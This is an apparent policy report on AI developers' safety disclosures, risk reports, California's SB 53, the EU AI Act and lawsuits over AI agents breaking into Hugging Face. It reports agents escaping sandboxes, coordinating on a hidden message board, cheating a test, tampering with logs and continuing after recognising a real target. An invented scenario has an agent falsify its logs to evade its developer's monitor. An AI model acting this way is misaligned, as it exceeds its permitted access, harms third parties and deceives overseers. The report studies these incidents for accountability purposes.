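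On this reading, the developer is responsible even if another company's security was weak, because the developer chose the training tasks and rewards. Better barriers would also solve only part of the problem. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the agents for METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, and wrote *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* after six days at OpenAI. About 1,200 agents used the hidden message board, according to Greenblatt's summary. Within four hours the agents had found a way to cheat on the whole test, and they then worked for days to make the scoring system accept the cheating, even trying to tamper with logs. Tampering with test records would be a serious problem even if no agent ever left its sandbox.

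Anthropic's cases also support this reading, though less strongly. Its three models all had internet access they weren't supposed to have, but only one stopped after concluding that its target was real. Anthropic acknowledges that three incidents with different tasks can't establish that newer models behave better. But "operational failure" seems too generous a term for the behaviour of Opus 4.7, which continued after recognising that the system was real. The term better describes how the model got internet access.

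Developers would therefore need to measure how often a model tries to cross a boundary and whether it stops when it recognises one. OpenAI built a test of this kind after the incident. ChatGPT's normal instructions and surrounding software could reduce a model's tendency to attack infrastructure more than 100-fold. This is encouraging for the public product, but it also means developers must be especially careful when they remove those protections to measure a model's full ability.

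The choice of tasks matters too. Of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI is now expanding its use of rewards for models that identify a broken task, ask for help or stop safely.

A calculation with invented figures shows why developers need both kinds of measurement. In 10,000 test runs, one agent in 100 tries to escape, and the barrier stops 99% of attempts:

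- 10,000 × 1% = 100 attempts
- 100 × 1% = 1 expected escape

If each agent has to find its own way out, making attempts ten times rarer would reduce escapes as much as making the barrier ten times less likely to fail. But if the first to escape tells the other 99 how, all 100 may get out. A company therefore can't judge the barrier's strength without knowing how the agents behave, including whether they cooperate.

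OpenAI's technical report draws separate lessons for security and for alignment. A critic complained in *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* that the company thinks the problem is "mostly prosaic". That criticism seems too strong, since OpenAI also plans substantial changes to training. But Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers don't expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

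METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate what "motives" drove the most serious ones and how training produced them. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR would prefer outside researchers to conduct these investigations, or at least review them. OpenAI gave its outside investigators a narrower assignment, asking them to examine only July 7 to 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period includes the break-in at Hugging Face, but not the May training runs in which agents first left one another messages.

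## What do developers disclose, to whom and when?

OpenAI and Anthropic both told the public about their agents' break-ins, but each chose what to disclose and how soon. A company can call itself transparent whether it discloses a great deal or very little. The word becomes more definite if one asks what the company discloses, to whom, when, and whether an outsider could use the information to dispute the company's conclusion.

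A company can publish hundreds of pages about a model without giving outsiders enough detail to dispute its conclusions. If it says only that its staff tested the model and found little risk, readers must decide whether to trust it. Outside experts can challenge the tests themselves when the company publishes the questions, the scores and the score that would have changed its conclusion. A biologist could then object, for example, that the questions were too easy.

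| Document | Contents | Timing | What an outsider could dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Rules for present and future models | Before most of the decisions it governs | Whether the rules are strict enough |
| System card | One model's test results and safeguards | Usually at release | Whether the results justify the release |
| Anthropic's Risk Report | The risks of all its covered models together, including some unreleased ones | Every three to six months | The argument that the risk is low |
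| Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap | Goals for better protections | Updated as goals change | Whether Anthropic reached a goal |

The public can read all four, although Anthropic removes some material from its Risk Reports and Roadmap before publishing them. Laws in California and the EU now require some similar reports.

### Frameworks and system cards

A safety framework sets out what a company intends to do, so readers know what to look for later. Anthropic keeps earlier versions of its policy online. It has published each of the last four versions with a redline, a copy that marks every change, so readers can see which promises the company dropped.

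System cards report what happened with a particular model. In its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promises that for "major deployments" it will publish the scope of its testing, its evaluations in each Tracked Category, its reasons for releasing the model and any other decisive context. If the model is past the High threshold, OpenAI also promises information about safeguards. It may summarise or redact any of this to protect safety or intellectual property.

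OpenAI sets no deadline in that promise and doesn't define "major", so it could publish a month after a launch and still keep the promise. But it released GPT-6 Astra's system card with the model. Parts of the card are detailed enough for readers to dispute. OpenAI reported the biology scores both with and without refusals counted as correct, so outsiders can tell that Astra passed one of the four tests only because of how OpenAI counted refusals. The card is less useful on safeguards, because OpenAI doesn't say what refusal rate would have stopped the release.

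Google publishes similar documents, which it calls model cards. In November 2025, it added a separate report for Gemini 3 Pro on the tests under its Frontier Safety Framework. In the 2025 versions of that framework, Google DeepMind said it aimed to inform government authorities if a model reached a critical level and posed an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. A government might therefore learn of a danger before the public, but only after Google DeepMind had decided that the risk was material.

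### Late and missing system cards

In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it described as its most intelligent model, without a model card. It published one about three weeks later. Google said the release was experimental and that it planned to publish the card when the model became generally available. In April OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, and a spokesperson said none would follow because GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model.

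Each company relied on a label it had applied itself. Google's explanation is weaker because people could already use the model, so any risk from it had already begun. Outsiders missed less information in OpenAI's case because the company had published system cards for stronger reasoning models. In the 2023 White House pledge, companies promised public reports on significant new releases within its scope but set no deadline, so Google's delay didn't clearly break the pledge.

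Anthropic has also released a model before publishing part of the argument for its safety. When it launched Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it said a report on the risk of sabotage by the model would follow shortly. It published the report on February 10.

### Anthropic's Risk Reports

A system card covers one model on the day of its launch. Anthropic's Risk Reports assess every model that was public on a chosen coverage date, as well as some internal ones. Anthropic chooses a date no more than 30 days before publication. It introduced the coverage date in July 2026 so that staff could write a thorough report without adding last-minute developments.

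The August report used the whole allowance, with a coverage date of July 15 and publication on August 14. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that a month's delay would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seemed like quite a while. A model released the day after a coverage date could wait even longer. If the next report came six months after the last, the model would first appear in a Risk Report about seven months after its release.

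Anthropic limits this delay by promising a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed publicly. In April 2026 it published a risk report on a single model, Claude Mythos Preview.

Anthropic also has to report noteworthy cases in which its protections differed from what it had previously described. The most damaging disclosure in the August report came from this requirement. According to *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026), Anthropic had not run its biological weapons classifiers on the platforms where contractors give feedback on its models. The gap lasted from May 2025, when it first released models with those classifiers, until April 2026. About 50,000 people had access through these platforms and generated around 133 million exchanges.

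Outside vendors had vetted these people, and many vendors had no screening that could stop even the less skilled attackers Anthropic worries about. A setting meant for internal use had turned off blocking and logging. Anthropic later used a model to search the old transcripts, and the model flagged 1,197 as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 came from deliberate red-teaming, and 62 came from neither.

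A company that only wanted to look good would have left this out. Mowshowitz had been sceptical of Risk Reports but changed his mind because Anthropic revealed alarming things that he thought it had no obligation to disclose. He added the condition that Anthropic wasn't silently leaving out the worst. But the contractors' access also shows that a company can report candidly and still be wrong about which of its protections are working. Anthropic published its February report during those eleven months, when its ordinary reviewers could not see the unlogged traffic.

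Readers can dispute some parts of the August report much more easily than others. The section on misaligned models in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rests on eight numbered claims. One is that Anthropic would be "somewhat likely" to prevent catastrophic harm from misalignment that was widespread in a model but unknown to the company. Mowshowitz disputed this without needing private data, arguing that a company is unlikely to have dealt with a problem it hasn't detected.

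He found other claims hard to evaluate from outside. Anthropic argues, for example, that its training processes are somewhat unlikely to have produced hidden misalignment of this kind. To test that argument, an outsider would need to know in detail how Anthropic trained the models, which it protects as proprietary. Anthropic raised its overall rating for this danger from "very low" in February to "low" in August, and outsiders can assess the reasoning behind the new rating better than the evidence.

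### The evidence for one claim

In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic claimed a very low risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, automating research in any field. Models had begun to score too well on most of its autonomy tests for them to be much help, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools.

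METR saw the questions and other private material when it reviewed the claim. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* lets readers compare what Anthropic published with what it withheld.

| Evidence | What the public could read | What Anthropic showed METR |
|---|---|---|
| Final result | No participant believed that the model met the threshold | One participant had never directly answered the question |
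| First answers | Five of the 16 first gave a less reassuring answer, and Anthropic then followed up with them | Summaries of the follow-ups, but not the full conversations |
| Wording | Only a summary of the survey | The full questions, including a lowest possible answer of "<50% chance" |
| Other evidence | A summary of how Anthropic watches for faster progress | Some results of that monitoring, and examples of the model's mistakes |

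The missing wording changes what the result means, because an employee who thought there was a 1% chance that the model could do the job would have ticked the same box as one who thought there was a 40% chance. Anthropic could have reported the same result even if all 16 employees had thought the chance was 40%, which few people would call a very low risk.

Anthropic contacted only the employees whose survey answers implied more risk. METR thought this could push a survey's results in one direction, though it had no reason to believe that Anthropic had strongly pressured anyone. Anthropic told employees in the survey's title and introduction that their answers would help decide whether the model reached a higher safety level. METR expected Anthropic to correct its statement about a participant who hadn't directly answered.

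METR concluded that the evidence in Anthropic's Risk Report was inadequate, and that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's claim based on the report alone. It accepted the claim because it had tested the model itself, and because the public had used the model for months without any credible reports of it automating a dangerous field of research.

Anthropic had argued that the model couldn't fully automate AI research. One of METR's objections was that a model could greatly accelerate research while people still chose its direction. Any careful reader could have noticed this gap from the published reasoning alone.

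The August claim about automated research was harder to settle. METR saw a private version of the report and extensive other data. Its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold by July 15. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The public therefore knows that METR doubted part of Anthropic's account, but can't fully follow its reasoning.

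### Goals that Anthropic grades in public

The Frontier Safety Roadmap lists Anthropic's goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy, and the company reports publicly on whether it meets them. Anthropic promises to try not to weaken a goal just because the company can't achieve it. When it completes or substantially changes a goal, it moves the old wording to an archive, *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. Readers can then compare the result with the original promise and see, for example, that the test of Anthropic's automated attacker left out chemical weapons.

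This works best when a goal has a result that outsiders can see. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that it had achieved two goals. The first was to launch its "moonshot" security projects, and Anthropic replaced it with more detailed goals for those projects. The second was to finish a "comprehensive internal report" on how changes to data retention could improve its safeguards. Because the report is internal, outsiders have to trust Anthropic that it is comprehensive and that it led to changes.

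Even so, a public goal with a deadline is better than a private one, because employees can cite it when they need money or computing power for safety work, and missing the deadline is embarrassing. Anthropic intends the Roadmap to have this effect, because safety work often competes with its immediate commercial priorities.

### Models that stay inside the company

Companies use some models internally for months before release and never release others. Anthropic's policy requires it to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model could pose risks from misalignment or automated research significantly greater than those of any model it has analysed publicly. Its Risk Reports also cover internal models that could pose significantly greater risks of these kinds than earlier models, including, at a minimum, any model it is using for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

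The 30 days begin when Anthropic determines that a model is significantly riskier, and the policy sets no deadline for that decision. If staff used a model for ten weeks before the decision, the public could wait 100 days from its first use for the disclosure. A fixed deadline counted from the first internal use would be easier to check, although the company would sometimes have to publish before it understood the model well.

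The rule also leaves out weapons and cyberattack. Leaving out weapons is reasonable for a model that only employees can use, because terrorists would first have to steal it or recruit someone with access. The omission of cyberattack is harder to justify, since an unreleased OpenAI model did most of the damage at Hugging Face.

Outsiders have sometimes learned about such a model by accident. In March 2026 Fortune reported that a data leak had revealed Anthropic's Mythos before the company announced it. The leaked material included a draft announcement that warned of significant new cybersecurity risks and described a cautious release, starting with a small group of users. Anthropic evidently planned to tell the public, but its current policy would not require it to do so before release because of a model's cyber ability alone.

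In its August Risk Report, Anthropic deliberately disclosed an unreleased model, which it called Model 2. It uses the model heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data. The company told Axios that Model 2 was one of many exploratory versions it trains without intending to release (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026).

Mowshowitz pointed to two of Anthropic's measurements. On the company's general index of capabilities, Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead, which he put at about a month of progress. On a test of how well a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8%, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. An outsider who saw only the general index would have missed the larger improvement, which is the one relevant to automated research.

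OpenAI may not have to publish results for every system it commits to testing. Its Preparedness Framework applies to important agents used only inside the company, if they substantially advance what AI can do. But it promises disclosure only for "major deployments" and doesn't specify whether internal use can count as one.

OpenAI disclosed more about Astra than it had promised. It published its August warning about the model's cyber ability within a day of reaching its conclusion and almost four weeks before the release. This gave defenders some time to prepare, though the warning contained much less evidence than the system card that followed.

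Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, the four largest American developers of frontier models, have also let outsiders look at how they use AI agents internally. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, they took part in a pilot assessment of whether misaligned agents could operate inside the companies without permission. METR wrote that, except where noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Participation was voluntary and the assessment covered one month, so it can't replace a standing rule about internal models.

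### What staff can see

Employees can compare a company's public account with what they see at work, so they are better placed than most outsiders to notice an omission. Anthropic promises to share complete Risk Reports with at least 200 of its employees, and minimally redacted ones with all staff who have regular clearance. Before July 2026, it had promised the complete version to everyone with regular clearance. It made the change because some information is both important to the risk assessment and too sensitive to share across a growing company.

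Anthropic expects these readers to speak up if the public version omits so much that an outsider couldn't judge its conclusions. It doesn't say how it will choose them. Two hundred people from many teams would be a useful check, but a much weaker one if most of them had helped write the report or worked under someone who had.

OpenAI's employees may request a summary of a model's test results and of the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive information. But they need to know there is something to request, and a summary can omit details that would have raised doubts. Anthropic's arrangement gives staff more to check, although neither company promises to tell the public about staff objections.

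### Sharing news of incidents

In the White House pledge, companies also promised to share information with one another and with governments about managing risks and about attempts to get around safeguards. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Private sharing lets companies exchange details that would help attackers if published, but outsiders can't easily tell how much they exchange or how quickly.

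One developer's public disclosure can prompt another to check its own records. Within nine days of OpenAI disclosing the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic had searched its records and reported three cases. Anthropic already had the transcripts but had not checked them for such cases until OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to.

Anthropic's first search was incomplete. A follow-up letter from the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, complained that Anthropic had not fully answered which models and period the search covered, or whether it could affirm that there were only three incidents. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, Anthropic found a set that the search had missed, including one of a further incident, a January break-in by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

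Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) disclosed this fourth case on September 9. By then, the company had widened its search from about 141,000 transcripts to about 481 million. It first looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and then had Claude review the 9.2 million transcripts that matched. It found the same four incidents and no others as severe, and it had notified everyone affected. The wider search makes the final count much more credible than the first, although the count still depends on the company's own model detecting misconduct by related models.

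The January break-in went undisclosed for about eight months because Anthropic hadn't noticed it, so a reporting deadline wouldn't have helped. Earlier warnings from other developers might have helped. If OpenAI had told them in May, when one of its teams first noticed agents reaching the internet, Anthropic could have begun its search almost two months sooner.

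## What happens when a law defines the same terms?

California and the European Union have turned parts of the companies' voluntary frameworks into legal duties. California's law is the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. The EU acted through its AI Act and a Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they follow the Act's rules for general-purpose models. In both places, developers still write their own frameworks, set thresholds and report on their tests, as they had already chosen to do. But lawmakers defined the dangers themselves, and their definitions don't match the companies'.

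### What California requires

Most of the duties in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including those used for later fine-tuning. Whether a model such as GPT-4.1 counts as a frontier model under SB 53 depends on how much computation went into it, whatever its developer calls it.

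Each of these developers must publish and follow a framework that describes its approach to ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessments, the security of unreleased weights and the risks of internal use. SB 53 doesn't specify how strict the approach must be, so a company can obey the law by following a weak framework. A company can also weaken a strong framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

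SB 53 requires a developer to publish a summary of its risk assessments by the time it releases a new model. In 2025, Google published its model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro three weeks after releasing the model, a delay it would have had trouble justifying under SB 53. Google might have argued that the release was experimental, because the law's definition of deployment excludes giving outsiders a model mainly to develop or evaluate it. But that argument would be hard to make about a model that Google offered to the general public.

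For models in internal use, the developer sends summaries of its risk assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. The public doesn't see these summaries. In the documents it publishes, the developer may redact trade secrets and material that would endanger security or public safety, but it must describe and justify the redactions as far as it safely can and keep the original text for five years.

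*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the aim as producing evidence for later policy. Companies know the most about the technology, so the state trusts them to design their own practices and then checks what they report.

### Catastrophic risk in numbers

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to one of two outcomes in a single incident: death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also do at least one of three things:

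- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

These limits are much lower than OpenAI's. If a model helped someone kill 60 people with a nerve agent, the deaths would exceed California's limit but not OpenAI's, which is thousands of deaths.

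The statute covers cyberattacks more narrowly than OpenAI's policy does. If criminals used a model to find flaws in a bank's systems but directed every step themselves, the attack would probably fall outside the statute's definition, even if it caused $5 billion in damage, because people supervised the model throughout. OpenAI's cyber thresholds cover this kind of help.

SB 53 also addresses marginal risk by letting a developer disregard the risk from information that the public could already get in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model, such as a textbook. Information available only from a competitor's chatbot doesn't qualify.

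### Which incidents a company must report

A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The report only has to include the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use. California exempts these reports from its public records law, so they may never become public.

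The California Legislature listed four kinds of incident. Three of them, including the one about security, require actual harm. A company has to report the theft of its model weights only if the theft results in death or bodily injury. If a foreign intelligence service copied the world's most capable model, the model's developer would not have to report it under that clause until someone was hurt.

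An invented incident shows how the four kinds work. During an internal test of coding skill, an unreleased agent escapes its sandbox, enters an ambulance service's dispatch system and deletes records. It writes false entries in its own log so that the developer's monitor detects nothing unusual. Repairs cost $40 million, and nobody is hurt.

| Kind of critical safety incident | Does the invented incident qualify? |
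|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to, changes to or theft of model weights, resulting in death or bodily injury | No, because nobody touched the weights |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about | No, because the damage is 4% of the $1 billion limit and nobody was hurt |
| Loss of control that causes death or bodily injury | No, because nobody was hurt |
| Deception of the developer to get around its controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Open to dispute |

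The last kind has an exception for tests designed to elicit deception, but this test measured coding skill, so the exception wouldn't apply. The false log entries look like deception. The dispute would be over "materially increased catastrophic risk", for which SB 53 sets no numerical threshold. The company could argue that $40 million is far below $1 billion. The state could answer that a model able to disable an ambulance service unnoticed could do much more harm next time.

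If a delayed ambulance had left one patient injured, the company would have to report the incident as a loss of control. If the dispatch system was still down and patients were in danger, the company would have to report it within 24 hours.

That injury would make no difference under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, because one injured patient is far below its threshold of thousands. OpenAI would instead consider what the break-in showed about the model's abilities. If the model could automate whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets, OpenAI would rate it High and need safeguards before releasing it. An incident could therefore require a report to the state without changing OpenAI's rating, or the reverse.

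### Why the Hugging Face break-in wasn't reportable

At a legislative hearing on August 10, 2026, an official from the Office of Emergency Services said that the Hugging Face hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local. The committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said it was unclear whether any company was complying with the law.

Arnold and Llerena (2026) had examined the same question in July, in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, and were less certain. They ruled out the three kinds of incident that require harm, and noted that public accounts didn't show whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. METR and Redwood Research later reported that agents had tried to tamper with logs, which makes the deception condition easier to meet. But Arnold and Llerena thought the hardest condition to meet was the increase in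 catastrophic risk, and the attempts to tamper with logs don't settle whether that risk increased.

Their main objection to the test is that a company must decide whether an incident shows deception and greater risk before it has to report, although the state needs the report to find out. They would make theft of weights and loss of control reportable even when nobody is harmed. The Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that lawmakers didn't intend every cybersecurity incident at an AI company to be reportable. That concern is fair where reports are long and costly, but SB 53 requires little more than a paragraph, so the state could handle many more of them.

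State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the incident. That bill, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would also have required yearly outside audits and a means of shutting models down.

OpenAI opposed SB 1047 and lobbied against SB 53, but in August 2026 it asked California to strengthen SB 53. It wanted the law to require companies to monitor for serious incidents while training and evaluating models, and to have stronger cybersecurity throughout development. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California*, reports one expert's view that the extra cost could hold back OpenAI's smaller competitors. Even if it does, the proposal would address the part of development in which the agents escaped.

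New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow California's SB 53 in how they define a critical safety incident, so their definitions have the same gaps. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would amend it to resemble SB 53 more closely. The act's requirements are due to begin on January 1, 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days under SB 53.

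### The EU's systemic risk and security goal

The EU's AI Act defines "systemic risk" without setting a threshold for deaths or financial damage. It means a risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models that could spread widely and significantly affect the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because they could harm health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Code of Practice directs companies to four such risks in particular: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattack; loss of control; and harmful manipulation, which California's definition leaves out.

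Companies that sign the Code must set a "Security Goal" that names the kinds of attackers their protections should stop. These must include insiders as well as outsiders who don't work for a state. The goal gives testers an attacker to imitate, which OpenAI's list of practices for High models does not, but the company still decides how strong that attacker is.

The Code also sets its own deadlines for reporting serious incidents, from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to health or property. Serious cybersecurity breaches have a five-day deadline, separate from the one for deaths. If the invented attack on the ambulance service happened in Europe and the Act applied to the test, it would therefore be much easier to bring under the Code than under SB 53.

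Signing the Code is voluntary, and Meta declined in 2025. A company that doesn't sign must still comply with the AI Act and show in some other way that it does.

### Two sets of definitions

Companies have responded by keeping the legal terms separate from their own. Anthropic uses the plain meaning of "catastrophic risk" in its Responsible Scaling Policy and addresses statutory definitions, such as California's, in separate compliance frameworks. The phrase may therefore mean different things in different Anthropic documents.

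OpenAI uses its Frontier Governance Framework as its framework under SB 53 and as a public summary of the longer framework it keeps under the EU Code. In the Frontier Governance Framework, "systemic risk" means both California's catastrophic risks and the EU's systemic risks.

| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | OpenAI's own approach to the most serious risks | Legal duties in California and the EU |
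| Size of harm | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage from one incident |
| Levels | High and Critical | Tiers 1 to 3 |
| Manipulation | Outside the framework | Included, but with no defined tiers |
| Loss of control | Several Research Categories | Three tiers, mostly exploratory |

For weapons and cyberattack, Tiers 2 and 3 repeat the High and Critical definitions almost word for word. So although the legal framework uses a much lower figure for harm, a model needs nearly the same capabilities to reach a higher tier. OpenAI could defend this, since a model that helps a novice make a nerve agent might lead to 60 deaths or 6,000. But the lower legal limit may do little to make OpenAI's capability tests stricter.

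The tiers for loss of control include a threshold for evading oversight, and the Preparedness Framework has no comparable one. A model reaches Tier 2 if it has roughly the impact of an expert on long, complex tasks and can reliably evade several methods of detection, including monitoring of its written reasoning. OpenAI gives finding and exploiting gaps in monitoring as an example.

OpenAI's summary of the California definition is also slightly inaccurate. It refers to more than 50 "fatalities", while the statute also counts serious injuries. An incident that seriously injured 60 people and killed none would exceed the statute's threshold. OpenAI writes that its definition "includes" risks of more than 50 fatalities, so the summary doesn't strictly exclude this case.

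### What regulators can enforce

California's SB 53 legally requires large developers to comply with their published frameworks, whereas a company that breaks a voluntary promise may suffer only embarrassment. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about compliance with the framework, unless the company made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time. The state's Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to the law firm O'Melveny.

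It therefore matters which document counts as the framework. OpenAI gives that role to its Frontier Governance Framework. But OpenAI's promise to stop developing a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards is in its Preparedness Framework, so breaking that promise might not violate the duty to comply. A court could still treat a false statement about the promise as misleading.

The duty to comply also gives companies a reason to make vague commitments, because a company that promised an outside review of every model would be easier to prosecute than one that promised nothing definite. SB 53 requires a framework to cover the use of outside assessors, and OpenAI's legal framework says the company "may solicit and obtain input from external experts". OpenAI could consult no experts and still argue that it had complied with that sentence.

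The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models since August 2, 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million. By comparison, a $1 million penalty in California is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company large enough to need a framework, although a case might involve several violations.

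Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on December 4 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, possibly that month, over their agents' break-ins. One obstacle is the AI Act's exemption for research, testing and development on a model before a company puts it on the market. Some lawyers argue that the Act therefore doesn't cover internal tests, The Next Web reported in October.

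The argument is strongest for OpenAI's research model, which the company never intended to release. It would be weaker for any model that was already on sale in Europe when it was used in a test. The Act's exemption also doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. The Commission could argue that a test became real-world testing once agents entered Hugging Face's servers, and OpenAI could answer that it had planned an isolated test. The exemption is sensible for work that stays in the laboratory, but the owner of a hacked server suffers the same damage whether or not the model is on sale.

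### The lawsuits over Hugging Face

The first lawsuit relied on an ordinary hacking law. On September 29, 2026, the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI in San Francisco. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that the group accuses OpenAI of knowingly accessing Hugging Face's computers without permission, or causing somebody or something else to do so. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

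The group also cites a California law, in force since January 2026, under which a company that developed or used an AI can't defend itself by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law would stop OpenAI from blaming its agents, but it wouldn't by itself prove that OpenAI acted knowingly. The case may therefore depend on what staff understood from the warnings they saw in May and June.

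State and federal officials were also investigating. On October 2, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* (Duball) described a subpoena from California Attorney General Rob Bonta and reports that the US Federal Trade Commission was likely to escalate its own inquiry into OpenAI and other developers.

California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16. The caption of the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. California alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, but broke its own internal policies and missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped. The state also says OpenAI told the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of agents more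 than 80 times during testing.

California wants a court to order changes at OpenAI and make it give up profits from the alleged practices. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the state also seeks $2,500 per violation. At that rate, 400 violations would equal one maximum penalty under SB 53, so how the court counts violations could matter more than the rate. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models could affect the company much more than either penalty.

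OpenAI's spokesperson said that the state appeared to be singling the company out over a problem every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He pointed to the technical and independent reports that OpenAI had published and the safeguards it had strengthened since July. Other developers' incidents show that the problem is widespread, but they are not evidence against the claim that OpenAI misdescribed its own testing.

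If California wins on that claim, a company's public assurances about safety could bind it even where SB 53 doesn't. The state would still have to show what the assurances meant and that they were misleading. That is easier when the company has named a specific safeguard than when it has only promised to be careful.

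## What do outside ratings of these commitments measure?

Academics and nonprofit groups base the four main ratings of developers' commitments on documents, many of which the companies wrote themselves. The raters can't see most of what a company does, so the ratings don't measure how safe each company is. Each group of raters also chose different documents, so a company can do well in one rating and badly in another in the same year.

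### Evidence that companies kept the 2023 pledge

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked how well companies had carried out the 2023 pledge. Seven companies signed it in July 2023, eight more that September, and Apple in July 2024. The researchers divided the pledge's eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using its own wording. One indicator is whether the company has a programme for detecting insider threats. Two researchers scored all 16 companies on every indicator, using only what each company had published by the end of 2024 and excluding leaks and press reports. Companies could therefore control their own scores by deciding what to publish.

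On average, companies satisfied 53.3% of the indicators. OpenAI satisfied 25 of the 30 (83.3%) and Apple only four (13.3%). The seven companies that signed first, in July 2023, averaged 69.0%, while the eight that signed in September averaged 44.6%. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the pledge fitted the first group's existing business better. The individual scores support this, since the six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places and Inflection, the only July signatory outside the Forum, scored 36.7%.

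| Commitment | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Watermarks and similar labels | 4 | 92% |
| Public reporting | 7 | 64% |
| Research on societal risks | 4 | 55% |
| Information sharing | 4 | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 3 | 35% |
| Help with society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |
| Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 34% |
| Security of model weights | 3 | 23% |

The result for watermarks is partly misleading because many of the fourteen companies that got full marks don't make models that produce images or sound, so they had nothing to label. The eight companies that do make such models averaged about 84%, still higher than the average for any other commitment.

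Weight security had the lowest average, at 23% in the researchers' detailed scores and 17% in their summary. The figures differ because Palantir has full marks in the first and zero in the second. Either way, most companies scored zero. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each got two of the three points. Anthropic described a programme against insider threats, while OpenAI and Microsoft described secure research environments and access controls.

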